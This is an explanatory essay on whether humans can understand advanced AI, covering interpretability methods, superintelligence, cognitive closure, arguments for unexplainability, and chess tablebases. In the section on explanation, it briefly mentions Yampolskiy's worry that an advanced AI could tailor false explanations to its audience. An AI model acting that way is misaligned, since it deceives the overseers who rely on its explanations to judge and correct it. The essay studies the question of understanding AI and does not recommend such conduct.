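# Can humans understand advanced AI? Speed, memory, copying and goals as barriers

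## What it would mean for a mind to be beyond human understanding

Whether people can understand the artificial intelligence (AI) they build is a question for both computer science and philosophy. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus, 2016), an article for a general audience, the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein discussed artificial neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He observed that engineers could inspect everything such a program did and still have very little idea how or why it did it.

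The networks of 2016 sorted photographs and scored insurance customers. Their successors write software, solve competition mathematics and operate computers. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes of an intellect "we don't fully understand". So the question is back, and it now matters more whether the lack of understanding is permanent. Ten years of work might be enough to understand a system that nobody understands today, but a system that no human could ever understand would call for quite different plans.

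### Four grades of understanding

Part of the difficulty is that "understand" has several meanings. Nautilus describes a 2016 workshop on interpretability, research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. The closing panel tried to define the term and produced as many definitions as it had members. It helps to split understanding into four grades: predicting what a system does, changing it by intervention, describing its mechanism, and grasping its reasons.

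Someone can predict what a system will do, intervene on it, explain its mechanism or grasp the reasons for its choices without being able to do the others. Take a car with satellite navigation. The driver can predict that the car will slow when she presses the brake, even if she has never seen a brake pad. Her neighbour repairs the headlights by swapping fuses until they come on, without any theory of how they work. A mechanic can describe how pressure on the pedal becomes pressure in a fluid and pushes the pads against the disc. There are no reasons to grasp in a brake's behaviour, but the navigation system chooses a side street because there is a jam on the main road. A passenger who hears about the jam on the radio can grasp that reason while knowing nothing about how the device computes routes.

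Prediction is the least demanding grade of understanding, and it can mislead badly. Nautilus describes a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a medical team in Pittsburgh used machine learning to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of complications. Neural networks were right more often than any other method. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including an alarming one to send home patients who also had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital's records showed the opposite because staff sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they did very well. Caruana's group was certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen it by inspecting them.

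Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use an older division of understanding by David Marr, who studied vision and the brain. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system means knowing what problem it solves and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical material carries out that procedure. The procedure and the material both fall under mechanism, and the "why" is close to reasons. Marr's scheme has no separate category for prediction or intervention, although much of what people manage to do with AI is one or the other.

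A group of people may be able to understand a mind that no single person could. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but the firm that builds it does, in the sense that every part has someone who can explain it and the explanations fit together. Tools can also extend what people are able to understand. Bacteria are invisible to the naked eye, but we can study them with microscopes.

A practical limit on understanding comes from limited human time, memory or attention, and tools or division of labour might raise it. An in-principle limit would remain even with unlimited time, tools and teaching. The usual candidate for an in-principle limit is cognitive closure, which means that a kind of mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand something. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI will be incomprehensible to people in a comparably strong sense. If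 someone examines a neural network and fails to understand it, that failure should be treated as a practical limit unless there is an argument that the limit is one of principle.

### What is inside a language model

Most of the systems in dispute today are large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. Keller and Eisenmann explain how they work. The program first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary, and then with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes roughly what the token might mean. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so that "bat" loses its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier in the text, and then does further arithmetic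 on each vector. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The smallest unit in a layer is an artificial neuron, which turns many numbers into one:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are numbers from the layer below. The w's are weights, numbers that are set during training, as is b. Together they determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The function f is simple, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The result, a, is an activation, a number that the network computes anew for every token.

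The network's weights come from training, and nobody chooses them. The network predicts the next token of a text, and the training program measures the error and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Engineers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. Further rounds of training favour answers that human raters prefer, or teach the model to produce a chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers.

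Some neurons stand for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call these polysemantic. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 experiment in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations for the neurons of its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. The explanations tracked the behaviour of a little over a thousand neurons well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority. Many researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for one thing, such as a language or a number's last digit.

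Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Suppose one layer yields 4,000 activations for each token. The autoencoder converts those 4,000 numbers into a much longer list, say 60,000 entries, and then rebuilds the original 4,000 from the long list. Without some constraint the exercise would be pointless, since there is ample room to copy the numbers across. If x is the original list, z the long one and x̂ the rebuilt version, one common recipe trains the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

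‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term grows when the rebuilding is poor. The right-hand term grows with every nonzero entry of z, and λ sets its weight. Training balances the two terms, so only a few entries, perhaps some dozens, are active at a time. Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers label it after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can test the label by turning the entry up or down by hand and seeing how the model's output changes.

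Features connect into circuits, sets of features that together carry out one computation. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced the activity from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin, which let them identify Texas as a middle step inside the model.

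### Why reading every number is not enough

Developers can inspect every part of a language model, yet they keep finding abilities and behaviours that nobody foresaw from the code, the data and the objective. They understand the hardware, wrote the code that multiplies the matrices, and set the training objective, so a language model ought to be an easy case on Marr's levels, as Keller and Eisenmann remark.

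The most obvious barrier to understanding a neural network is its size. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has over 60 million weights. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist who built tools for looking inside it, told Nautilus that understanding the network would require some understanding of those 60 million numbers. Reading them at one per second, without sleep, would take nearly two years. Language models have billions of weights, and reading one billion at that rate would take about 32 years.

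Someone who read every weight in a neural network would know all the numbers but could say almost nothing about what any of them was for, just as a person can copy out a book in an unknown script without learning the story. A single weight takes part in many unrelated computations, and what it contributes depends on the other weights. Explaining the network means finding a shorter description that leaves out nearly all the detail but keeps what matters. Such a description may not exist, and if it does, it may not use concepts people already have.

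Researchers may also find the description they hoped for. Yosinski's software identified a neuron in a network that responded to faces. It could also generate the picture that excited a given neuron most. With a rule that kept the pictures close to natural photographs, the results were ghostly but recognisable. Without the rule, they looked like television static. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told Nautilus that a complex model admits many explanations, and asked whether researchers simply pick the one they want. Her objection is strongest when researchers label a feature only by looking at examples. It is weaker when they also test the label by switching the feature off, because a wrong label will sooner or later lead to a wrong prediction about the result. Even with such tests, Keller and Eisenmann judge that current methods explain only a narrow subset of capabilities,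 prompts or neurons, and that circuit tracing fails on some prompts because not every feature has an interpretation.

### Speed, memory, copying and goals

All this would be true even of a network no smarter than its users. Discussions of more advanced AI usually name four more differences between machine minds and human ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed much of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he listed ten advantages available to digital minds. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from AI Impacts, reprints the list.

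Speed is the simplest barrier. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Bostrom compares this with a microprocessor running at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. This ratio compares components and overstates the difference in thinking speed, since a language model needs billions of operations to produce one token. Still, today's models already write faster than anyone reads. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a thousand times faster, would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Its supervisors could follow any given hour of that thinking, but they could not keep up with all of it.

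Human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information. Bostrom warns against comparing that directly with a computer's memory, but he expects digital minds to have larger working memories and suggests that they might grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work out step by step. Language models already have something like this larger memory. Older networks read word by word and lost the early chapters of a novel as they went, whereas current ones process their entire input in a single pass. It is less clear how much of that input a model can combine at once.

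A trained model is a file, so anyone with the weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and AI companies do this every day. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that regularly pool their data, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Today's copies share their weights, but what one works out in a conversation normally stays there unless somebody passes it on as text or uses it in later training. Copying also makes it unclear whom one is trying to understand. In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) discusses AI persons who could divide and merge at will, and argues that they would break any ethics of individual rights, because such an ethics needs stable persons that one can count. Asking what "it" intended also requires a stable, countable person.

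Goals are the least clear of the four barriers. Bostrom's list includes goal coordination, since identical copies could work towards one end more easily than human groups, which quarrel. A more troubling barrier to understanding would be goals organised in an unfamiliar way. People understand one another by assuming motives such as hunger, fear, pride and affection, and this works tolerably well with dogs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe biological minds as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds. A mind from elsewhere in that space need not want things in the way that animals do. Present-day models pursue the tasks that people set them, but whether they have lasting goals of their own is disputed.

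Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises the three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts. Copying is an easy way to produce these intellects, and common goals would keep them cooperating. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do work that other animals cannot. Greater memory might contribute to this ability. Strange goals are not a form of superintelligence, since an unintelligent creature could have them too.

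Today's models are fast and easy to copy, but that alone doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The speed and collective forms would mainly create practical limits to human understanding, because too much material would arrive too quickly from too many sources. Only the quality form raises the possibility of a limit in principle. The other two could still lead to such a limit, because Bostrom also holds that each form could eventually produce the others, and a machine that is only fast would have plenty of time to design a better one.

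### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no single scale of intelligence with frogs near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligent machines above them. They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count, so any single score depends on the weights chosen. Suppose a machine scores 9 for arithmetic and 2 for dexterity, and a person scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, the person has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, but if arithmetic counts double, the machine does, by about 6.7 to 5.3. On this view, humans seem general largely because they choose the tasks, and they leave out ones such as communicating with dolphins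 by echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the ladder with a measure of how closely an intelligence resembles ours, from familiar to strange. The resemblance can be in behaviour or in the mechanism that produces it. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs, so much so that it is hard to tell what they want, but they are still animals that move about, find food and mate. AI does not share even these traits with us, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that it will be easy for people to miss what such a system is doing.

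Their best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people cannot see, whereas critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers did not understand what they were sorting. A classifier may therefore agree with people on thousands of pictures while using different evidence, and only an occasional mistake reveals the difference.

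However, some data are hard to reconcile with the argument against single scales. The research group Epoch AI combined thirty-nine benchmarks, or standardised tests of AI, into one score. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this one dimension approximates the whole dataset well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores to a single component. We would not expect these results if the abilities of AI systems were only loosely connected.

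All these figures compare AI models with one another, though, and the models have similar architectures and training. They could fit a single scale even if people don't. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which constructs such a scale, acknowledges that capabilities probably depend on several skills and that two models could rank differently in different domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore stronger for comparing people with machines than for comparing machines with one another. Their prediction that people will probably keep outperforming AI at some things as long as the architectures differ is weaker, because machines could close every such gap and still work by methods nothing like ours.

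Strangeness and superiority are separate obstacles to understanding. An octopus is strange but not superior to us, while a human mind running on much faster hardware would outdo us but be entirely familiar. Something can also be both strange and superior and still be understood. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and works nothing like a person doing sums, yet engineers understand it fully. A remedy for one obstacle may also be useless against the other. More time and more readers help when a mind produces too much to read, but they help little if every reader lacks the same concept.

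A small device from 1996 shows that something can be strange to us without being more intelligent than we are. According to Nautilus, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart, by rearranging components over thousands of rounds. The circuit worked almost perfectly and used fewer parts than a human engineer would have. Some of those parts had no physical connection to the rest, but the circuit didn't work without them. Thompson experimented on it and found that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components, which engineers normally try to avoid, and that a change in room temperature was enough to make it fail.

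## Arguments that some machine thought can never be understood

Adrian Thompson was eventually able to explain his circuit because he could keep experimenting until its behaviour made sense. Several writers argue that people could not understand some machine thought even with endless experiments. One argument comes from the philosophy of mind and was not originally about machines. Yampolskiy bases another on the length of a complete explanation. The newest, from September 2026, relies on the mathematics of infinite sets.

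### Concepts that a mind cannot form

In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. The property may still be real. For example, monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist.

A mind that can't understand something may still notice that it needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas worked. Such a mind could watch iron rust and wonder why, but it would never find out because it could not form the idea of an atom.

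McGinn argues that people are in the same position when they ask how a brain produces consciousness. His argument has five premises:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why brains are conscious.
2. People could form a concept of that property only through introspection, through observing brains, or through inference from what they observe.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences, but not with how a brain produces them.
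4. Observation presents the brain as an object in space, and no arrangement of parts in space would explain an experience.
5. Inference from physical observations leads only to more physical concepts. People arrived at the idea of a molecule, for instance, by imagining much smaller versions of the objects they could see.

It would follow that people can never form the concept they need, even if the property itself is quite ordinary. McGinn adds that much greater general intelligence would not help if people still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. The missing concept may be simple, like the concept of what red looks like, which a person blind from birth lacks.

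The fourth premise is open to doubt. McGinn supports it by asking readers to imagine something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery, and he predicts that they will fail. But failing to imagine an answer is poor evidence that nobody could ever have one. McGinn himself mentions that John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and Locke now seems to have been wrong.

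Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to produce the true theory of something with being unable to grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn infers from people's bewilderment that the true theory is out of reach, but people could have the true theory and still be bewildered by it. Quantum mechanics is arguably an example, since physicists calculate with it to many decimal places but disagree about what it means. Researchers might one day have an equally good and baffling theory of a neural network.

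To apply to AI, McGinn's argument needs the further premise that networks form some of their concepts in ways that people cannot match. Networks do form concepts differently, by adjusting weights to reduce an error. But different processes can produce the same concepts. Researchers found, for example, that a network used Texas as a middle step between Dallas and Austin. The obstacles that McGinn describes are also missing. Researchers who study how a network reaches an answer want to explain a computation, all of which they can observe, and they do not have to get from physical data to something of a wholly different kind. If a network had conscious experiences, McGinn's argument would apply to how its hardware produced them, just as he applies it to the brains of bats. For the rest of a network's thinking, he shows that closure is a coherent possibility but gives no reason to expect it.

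### Pencil, paper and enough time

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the idea that some concepts are permanently beyond people. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch began with hardware, arguing that brains are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program a general-purpose computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He said people can raise both limits with technology. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

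Deutsch also considers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that extraterrestrials might have special brain hardware for comprehending something humans cannot, just as humans can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Deutsch replies that any such hardware could only be another computer. It would exchange signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job. A person who lacked the hardware could have the device fitted.

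The rest of a mind is software, in Deutsch's terms, and learning can change it. Patel challenged this by citing a survey that put between 21% and 24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, but that they might first have to learn a great deal of an unfamiliar culture, as people from a prehistoric society would. His claim is about what teaching could achieve in principle, and it could be true even if nearly everyone failed in practice.

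People can add to their memory with pencil and paper. The Deep Dish's *Book Review* of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* attributes to him the view that people can run any program, given a pencil, paper and enough time. This is true of language models, which consist of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, so anyone who can do long multiplication could in principle work out a model's next token by hand.

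A small language model with a billion weights needs roughly two billion operations for each token, a multiplication and an addition for every weight. A person doing one operation per second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 63 years to produce one token and about 1,270 years to produce a sentence of twenty. A million people could produce one token in about 33 minutes if the work divided evenly. The number of steps is therefore a practical limit that computers have already removed.

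But suppose the million people finish and the token is "Austin". Each of them has done about two thousand sums, and none has learned from those sums that the question was about a state capital, or that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Together they have predicted the model's output, which they could have done by running the program, but they still don't know the mechanism that produced it.

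The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, applies it to Deutsch. Understanding that depends on a person together with a mass of notes may belong to the whole system and not to the person. Notes help a mathematician because the important results end up back in her head, where she can reason with them.

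Another comment there concerns the Ackermann function, a short rule that produces gigantic numbers. The commenter says that, with endless paper and time, they could compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5 and still not understand the result. People can also understand a function without computing it. A student can learn the Ackermann rule in a few minutes and see why the numbers grow so fast, although nobody will ever write out that value in full. Deutsch similarly says that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, people could still name it and study its properties.

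This weakens the argument from universal computation, because being able to run any program does not show that a brain can understand every program. The discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also raises a problem with evidence, since people cannot search for a concept that people are unable to have. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could prove his view wrong. He defends it by asking anyone who declares something impossible to explain why, because an unexplained claim of impossibility could be made about anything. That is a good answer to people who say only that we might be to AI as ants are to us, but it is less effective against McGinn, who offers an explanation.

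McGinn and Deutsch disagree less than it seems. McGinn distinguishes absolute closure, where no possible mind could solve a problem, from relative closure, where one kind of mind cannot solve it but another could, as with arithmetic for armadillos and people. If people needed new brain hardware to acquire some concept, Deutsch would say they could still understand it, and McGinn could say they had become a different kind of mind. Whether the limit is then one of principle depends on whether a brain implant counts as a tool. One of the LessWrong commenters accepts that a gradually augmented version of themselves could come to understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it all to the present one, any more than they could have explained semiconductor physics to themselves in kindergarten.

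### Accurate explanations and short ones

Yampolskiy's argument in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) would work even if people could form every concept a machine uses. He makes two claims. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate. He separates both from his claim that people cannot predict what a smarter system will do. He does not apply them to every program, and he counts a noughts-and-crosses player as fully explainable.

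His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages on the basis of a hundred facts about the applicant. A complete explanation would list all hundred facts and every weight, but this would just be a copy of the network and would help nobody. An explanation that mentioned only the one or two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

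Yampolskiy tries to turn this dilemma into a proof. A good explanation has to be shorter than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. He compares this to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that it can be restored exactly. No method of lossless compression can shrink every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty string. If all eight were shortened, at least two would share an abbreviation, and nobody could tell which one it stood for.

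It is a theorem that some strings resist compression, but Yampolskiy's argument also needs two unproven assumptions. The first is that the decisions of advanced AI are among these strings, whereas he shows only that such strings exist. The second, which he builds into his definition, is that an explanation must preserve all the relevant information. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan may not want enough detail to reconstruct the bank's software.

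The paper uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem in a similar way. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. Yampolskiy treats an AI's decision as a mathematical conjecture and its explanation as a proof, and he infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this translation may not preserve the decision's meaning. Also, when a program finishes and produces an answer, the record of its steps is a proof that it would produce that answer, although there may be no proof that the answer was the best one available. The theorem might therefore prevent someone from justifying a decision, but not from explaining how the machine reached it.

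Yampolskiy also argues in the paper that people could never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has finitely many possible states and those minds have far more. This would follow if understanding something meant having a separate mental state for each of its states. But a child can understand how a wall of light switches works, even if the wall is large enough to have more possible states than a brain.

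Other steps rest on analogy. Universities require higher test scores for harder subjects, and adults cannot explain everything to a five-year-old, so Yampolskiy expects some concepts to demand more intelligence than any person has. He suggests a barrier at an IQ of 250, since nobody has scored that high. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) proposes measuring an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. To use this measure as evidence, one would first have to show that some algorithms score above the human maximum. The analogy with children also overlooks that most of what confuses a five-year-old can be taught to the same child ten years later.

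Yampolskiy compares people with simple kinds of computing machine that cannot recognise some patterns that more complex machines can. The results about those machines are also theorems. But he grants that people and superintelligent machines might belong to the same class, given infinite time, and says that people would fail "in practice". This concession weakens his opening claim that some decisions will never be explainable even in principle. His best-supported conclusion is that human understanding would face a very large practical limit.

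### Leaving things out

Scientists routinely give short, incomplete explanations. A physicist explains the pressure in a bottle of gas by the impacts of molecules on its walls, without saying where any particular molecule is. Listing every molecule's position would not help explain why the pressure rises when the gas gets hotter.

Yampolskiy's example of explaining things to children can also be used against his argument. Parents who are asked where babies come from may say that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, or they may say that a stork brings them. Neither answer is complete, but only the first is true. A demand for 100% accuracy obscures this difference, because an explanation can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave most things out.

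Suppose the mortgage network adds up a contribution from each of the hundred facts and approves anyone whose total is zero or more. One applicant's low income and large debts together contribute −5. If none of the other 98 facts can contribute more than 0.05, they can add at most 4.9, so the bank will refuse the loan whatever those facts are. The applicant's income and debts therefore explain the refusal with complete accuracy. For another applicant, the same two facts might contribute −3. The other 98 could then bring the total to zero or more, so the two facts alone would not explain the decision. A real neural network combines its inputs in more complicated ways, which makes the limits on each fact's effect harder to calculate, but the test is still whether anything the explanation omits could have changed the outcome.

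How much an explanation may omit depends on what people need it for. The refused applicant mainly wants to know what to change before applying again. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know whether a harmless-looking fact such as a postcode stands in for ethnicity across thousands of applications. Someone who has to guarantee that a system will never take a certain dangerous action needs a more complete explanation, because an omitted rare condition might trigger that action. Yampolskiy's worry is most serious in this last case. He adds that an advanced AI could tailor false explanations to its audience, so people might be satisfied with a bad explanation.

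Developers could also build systems that make only explainable decisions. Yampolskiy discourages this, arguing that such a system would sometimes pass over the best decision, which could itself be unsafe. He may be right in some cases, but in the pneumonia study only the readable method, which was less accurate, exposed the dangerous rule about asthma.

### More properties than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask about the distinctions inside a model rather than its decisions. They consider the possibility of xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. This possibility is stronger than that of an AI with far greater abilities than people, unwelcome goals or ideas that no scientist would have thought of, because people might still understand all of those once somebody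 explained them.

They define three sets. M contains the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H contains those members of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as location, sentiment or the tendency to refuse a request. X contains whatever is left:

X = M \ H

Every xeno-representation belongs to X, so the question is whether X has any members.

The formal argument starts from the model's internal state, which is the list of activations at some point in its computation. A property is any set of such states. The states in which the model is representing Paris form one property, but an arbitrary selection of states is also a property. The argument then compares the number of properties with the number of descriptions.

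Every description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet, so all possible descriptions can be numbered by listing the one-symbol strings in alphabetical order, then the two-symbol strings, and so on. Mathematicians call such a collection countable. An argument by Georg Cantor shows that the properties are not countable if activations can take infinitely many values. Given any numbered list of properties and an endless sequence of different states, one can build a new property that includes the first state exactly when the first property on the list leaves it out, the second state exactly when the second property leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so no such list can be complete.

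There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description in any language, including mathematics and computer code. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that X has any members. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary divisions of the space of states that the model never uses, so they do not belong to M. Pierucci and colleagues make this point too, and they treat the contents of X as a matter for experiment.

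One can go further than they do. A trained model is a finite file, so any distinction that its computation draws has a finite description, consisting of the weights and a note of where to look. All the indescribable properties must therefore lie outside M. But the description might be useless as an explanation. Any distinction in X is there because people have no concept for it, and we cannot learn whether they have one by counting descriptions.

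Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store activations with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between countable and uncountable then disappears, leaving the question of how long the descriptions are. A toy network of ten neurons, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible states. A property is either true or false of each state, so it can be written as a string of 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such strings, a number with 309 digits, and every property has a description because its string is one.

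Most of them have no description that is much shorter. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 strings with fewer than n − k bits to serve as descriptions. The fraction of n-bit strings that anyone could describe in under n − k bits is therefore at most

(2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1) / 2ⁿ < 1 / 2ᵏ

With n = 1,024 and k = 20, fewer than one property in a million has a description of under 1,004 bits. For almost all the others, going through the states one by one is close to the best one can do. This argument extends the counting that Yampolskiy uses to show that most strings are incompressible.

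It applies to strings picked at random, however, and the distinctions in a trained network are far from random. In the toy network, "the third neuron is on" is also a string of 1,024 bits, but it has a very regular pattern and a description of five words. The contrast is much greater in a real model. A layer with 4,000 activations of 16 bits each has 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so a random property would require a table with that many entries. A typical feature is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can specify with 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 64,000 bits, or about four pages of text.

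Training also favours distinctions that help to predict the data, which is mostly text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human concepts for this reason. But a short description does not guarantee understanding either. Four pages of numbers would mean nothing to most readers, and a one-page encryption program can turn a plain message into what looks like noise. Yampolskiy quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who observed in 1998 that the usual measure of compressibility reflects how much information a string contains, not how hard it is to understand.

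### Finding something without knowing what it means

The more useful part of the work by Pierucci and colleagues is a distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can find it by a stated method, reproduce it and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human concepts what it stands for. An astronomer can record the position and rhythm of a flashing object before anyone knows what it is. In terms of the grades of understanding, researchers could predict what a model will do, intervene on it and even describe part of its mechanism without grasping what the representation means.

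To recognise a xeno-representation, they would look for three signs:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing the structure changes the model's later computation or its behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of the structure, while the structure itself stays stable.

Suppose a feature became active for a broken promise in a dialogue, for music that seems about to end but continues, and for an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. People could label it "surprised expectation". If the feature stayed inactive for many other surprises, and turning it up had effects that people would not predict from the label, the label would be only an approximation. Researchers might try several better labels and find that each failed on new examples.

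The second sign calls for careful experiments. Pierucci and colleagues cite Menon and colleagues, who found that features from a sparse autoencoder can track an understandable property of the input but have little influence on what the network computes. Almost any large disturbance will also change a model's output, so researchers have to compare the effect of changing a feature with that of random disturbances of the same size. They should also test the effect on data they did not use to find the feature.

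Even a structure that showed all three signs would not demonstrate a limit in principle, because the third sign depends on the methods and concepts people have at the time. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of entropy, but students now learn it in a term. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, and they hope for partial translation and eventual understanding where possible. Arguing that a candidate would remain in X forever would require an argument like McGinn's, adapted to neural networks, for why humans could never form the concept.

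Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical. They do not take this as evidence that none exist, because researchers have mostly searched for concepts they already had.

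## Chess tables and proofs too large to hold in memory

Chess endings are a good test of memory as a barrier to understanding. Anyone who plays chess already has the concepts needed to follow an ending, and a computer can print every line of play for inspection. If people still can't say why a move wins, the likely obstacle is how much they would have to keep in mind.

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. Many also give the number of moves to checkmate. Tablebases are exact, whereas a playing program such as AlphaZero only estimates which side has the better position.

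### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a tablebase, a program starts from finished games and works backwards:

1. It lists every legal position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost in 0 for the player to move.
3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
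5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a full pass marks nothing new. Neither player can force a win from the positions left over, so they are draws.

The program also counts turns. The winner wants to finish quickly, so the count for a won position is one more than the smallest count among the lost positions the winner can move to. The loser wants to hold out, so the count for a lost position is one more than the largest count among the positions the loser can move to.

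Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, and Black has only a king. If the black king is on b8 and White is to move, the rook mates on h8, because it attacks the whole back row and the white king guards the squares in front. The final position is lost in 0, so the one before it is won in 1. Now put the black king on a8 with Black to move. Its only legal move is to b8, where White wins in 1, so this position is lost in 2. Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so programmers build the tables for those positions first.

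In 2012 a team at Moscow State University finished tables for almost all endings with seven pieces, counting the kings. They fill about 140 terabytes. A later set, Syzygy, needs only about 18 terabytes because it stores less about each position. There are about 424 trillion legal positions with seven pieces if mirror images count as one. A person who looked at each of them for one second, day and night, would need

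424 trillion seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 13.4 million years.

The longest forced win in these tables takes 549 moves, or 1,097 turns counting both players. Some accounts give 517, but that count stops at the first capture. Tournament rules usually let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so such wins hardly matter in practice.

A shorter example comes from the early 1990s, when Lewis Stiller's program found a win of more than 240 moves with rook and knight against two knights. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer and strong player, went through the moves and called them "beyond comprehension". He thought a grandmaster would do no better in such an ending than someone who had learned chess the day before.

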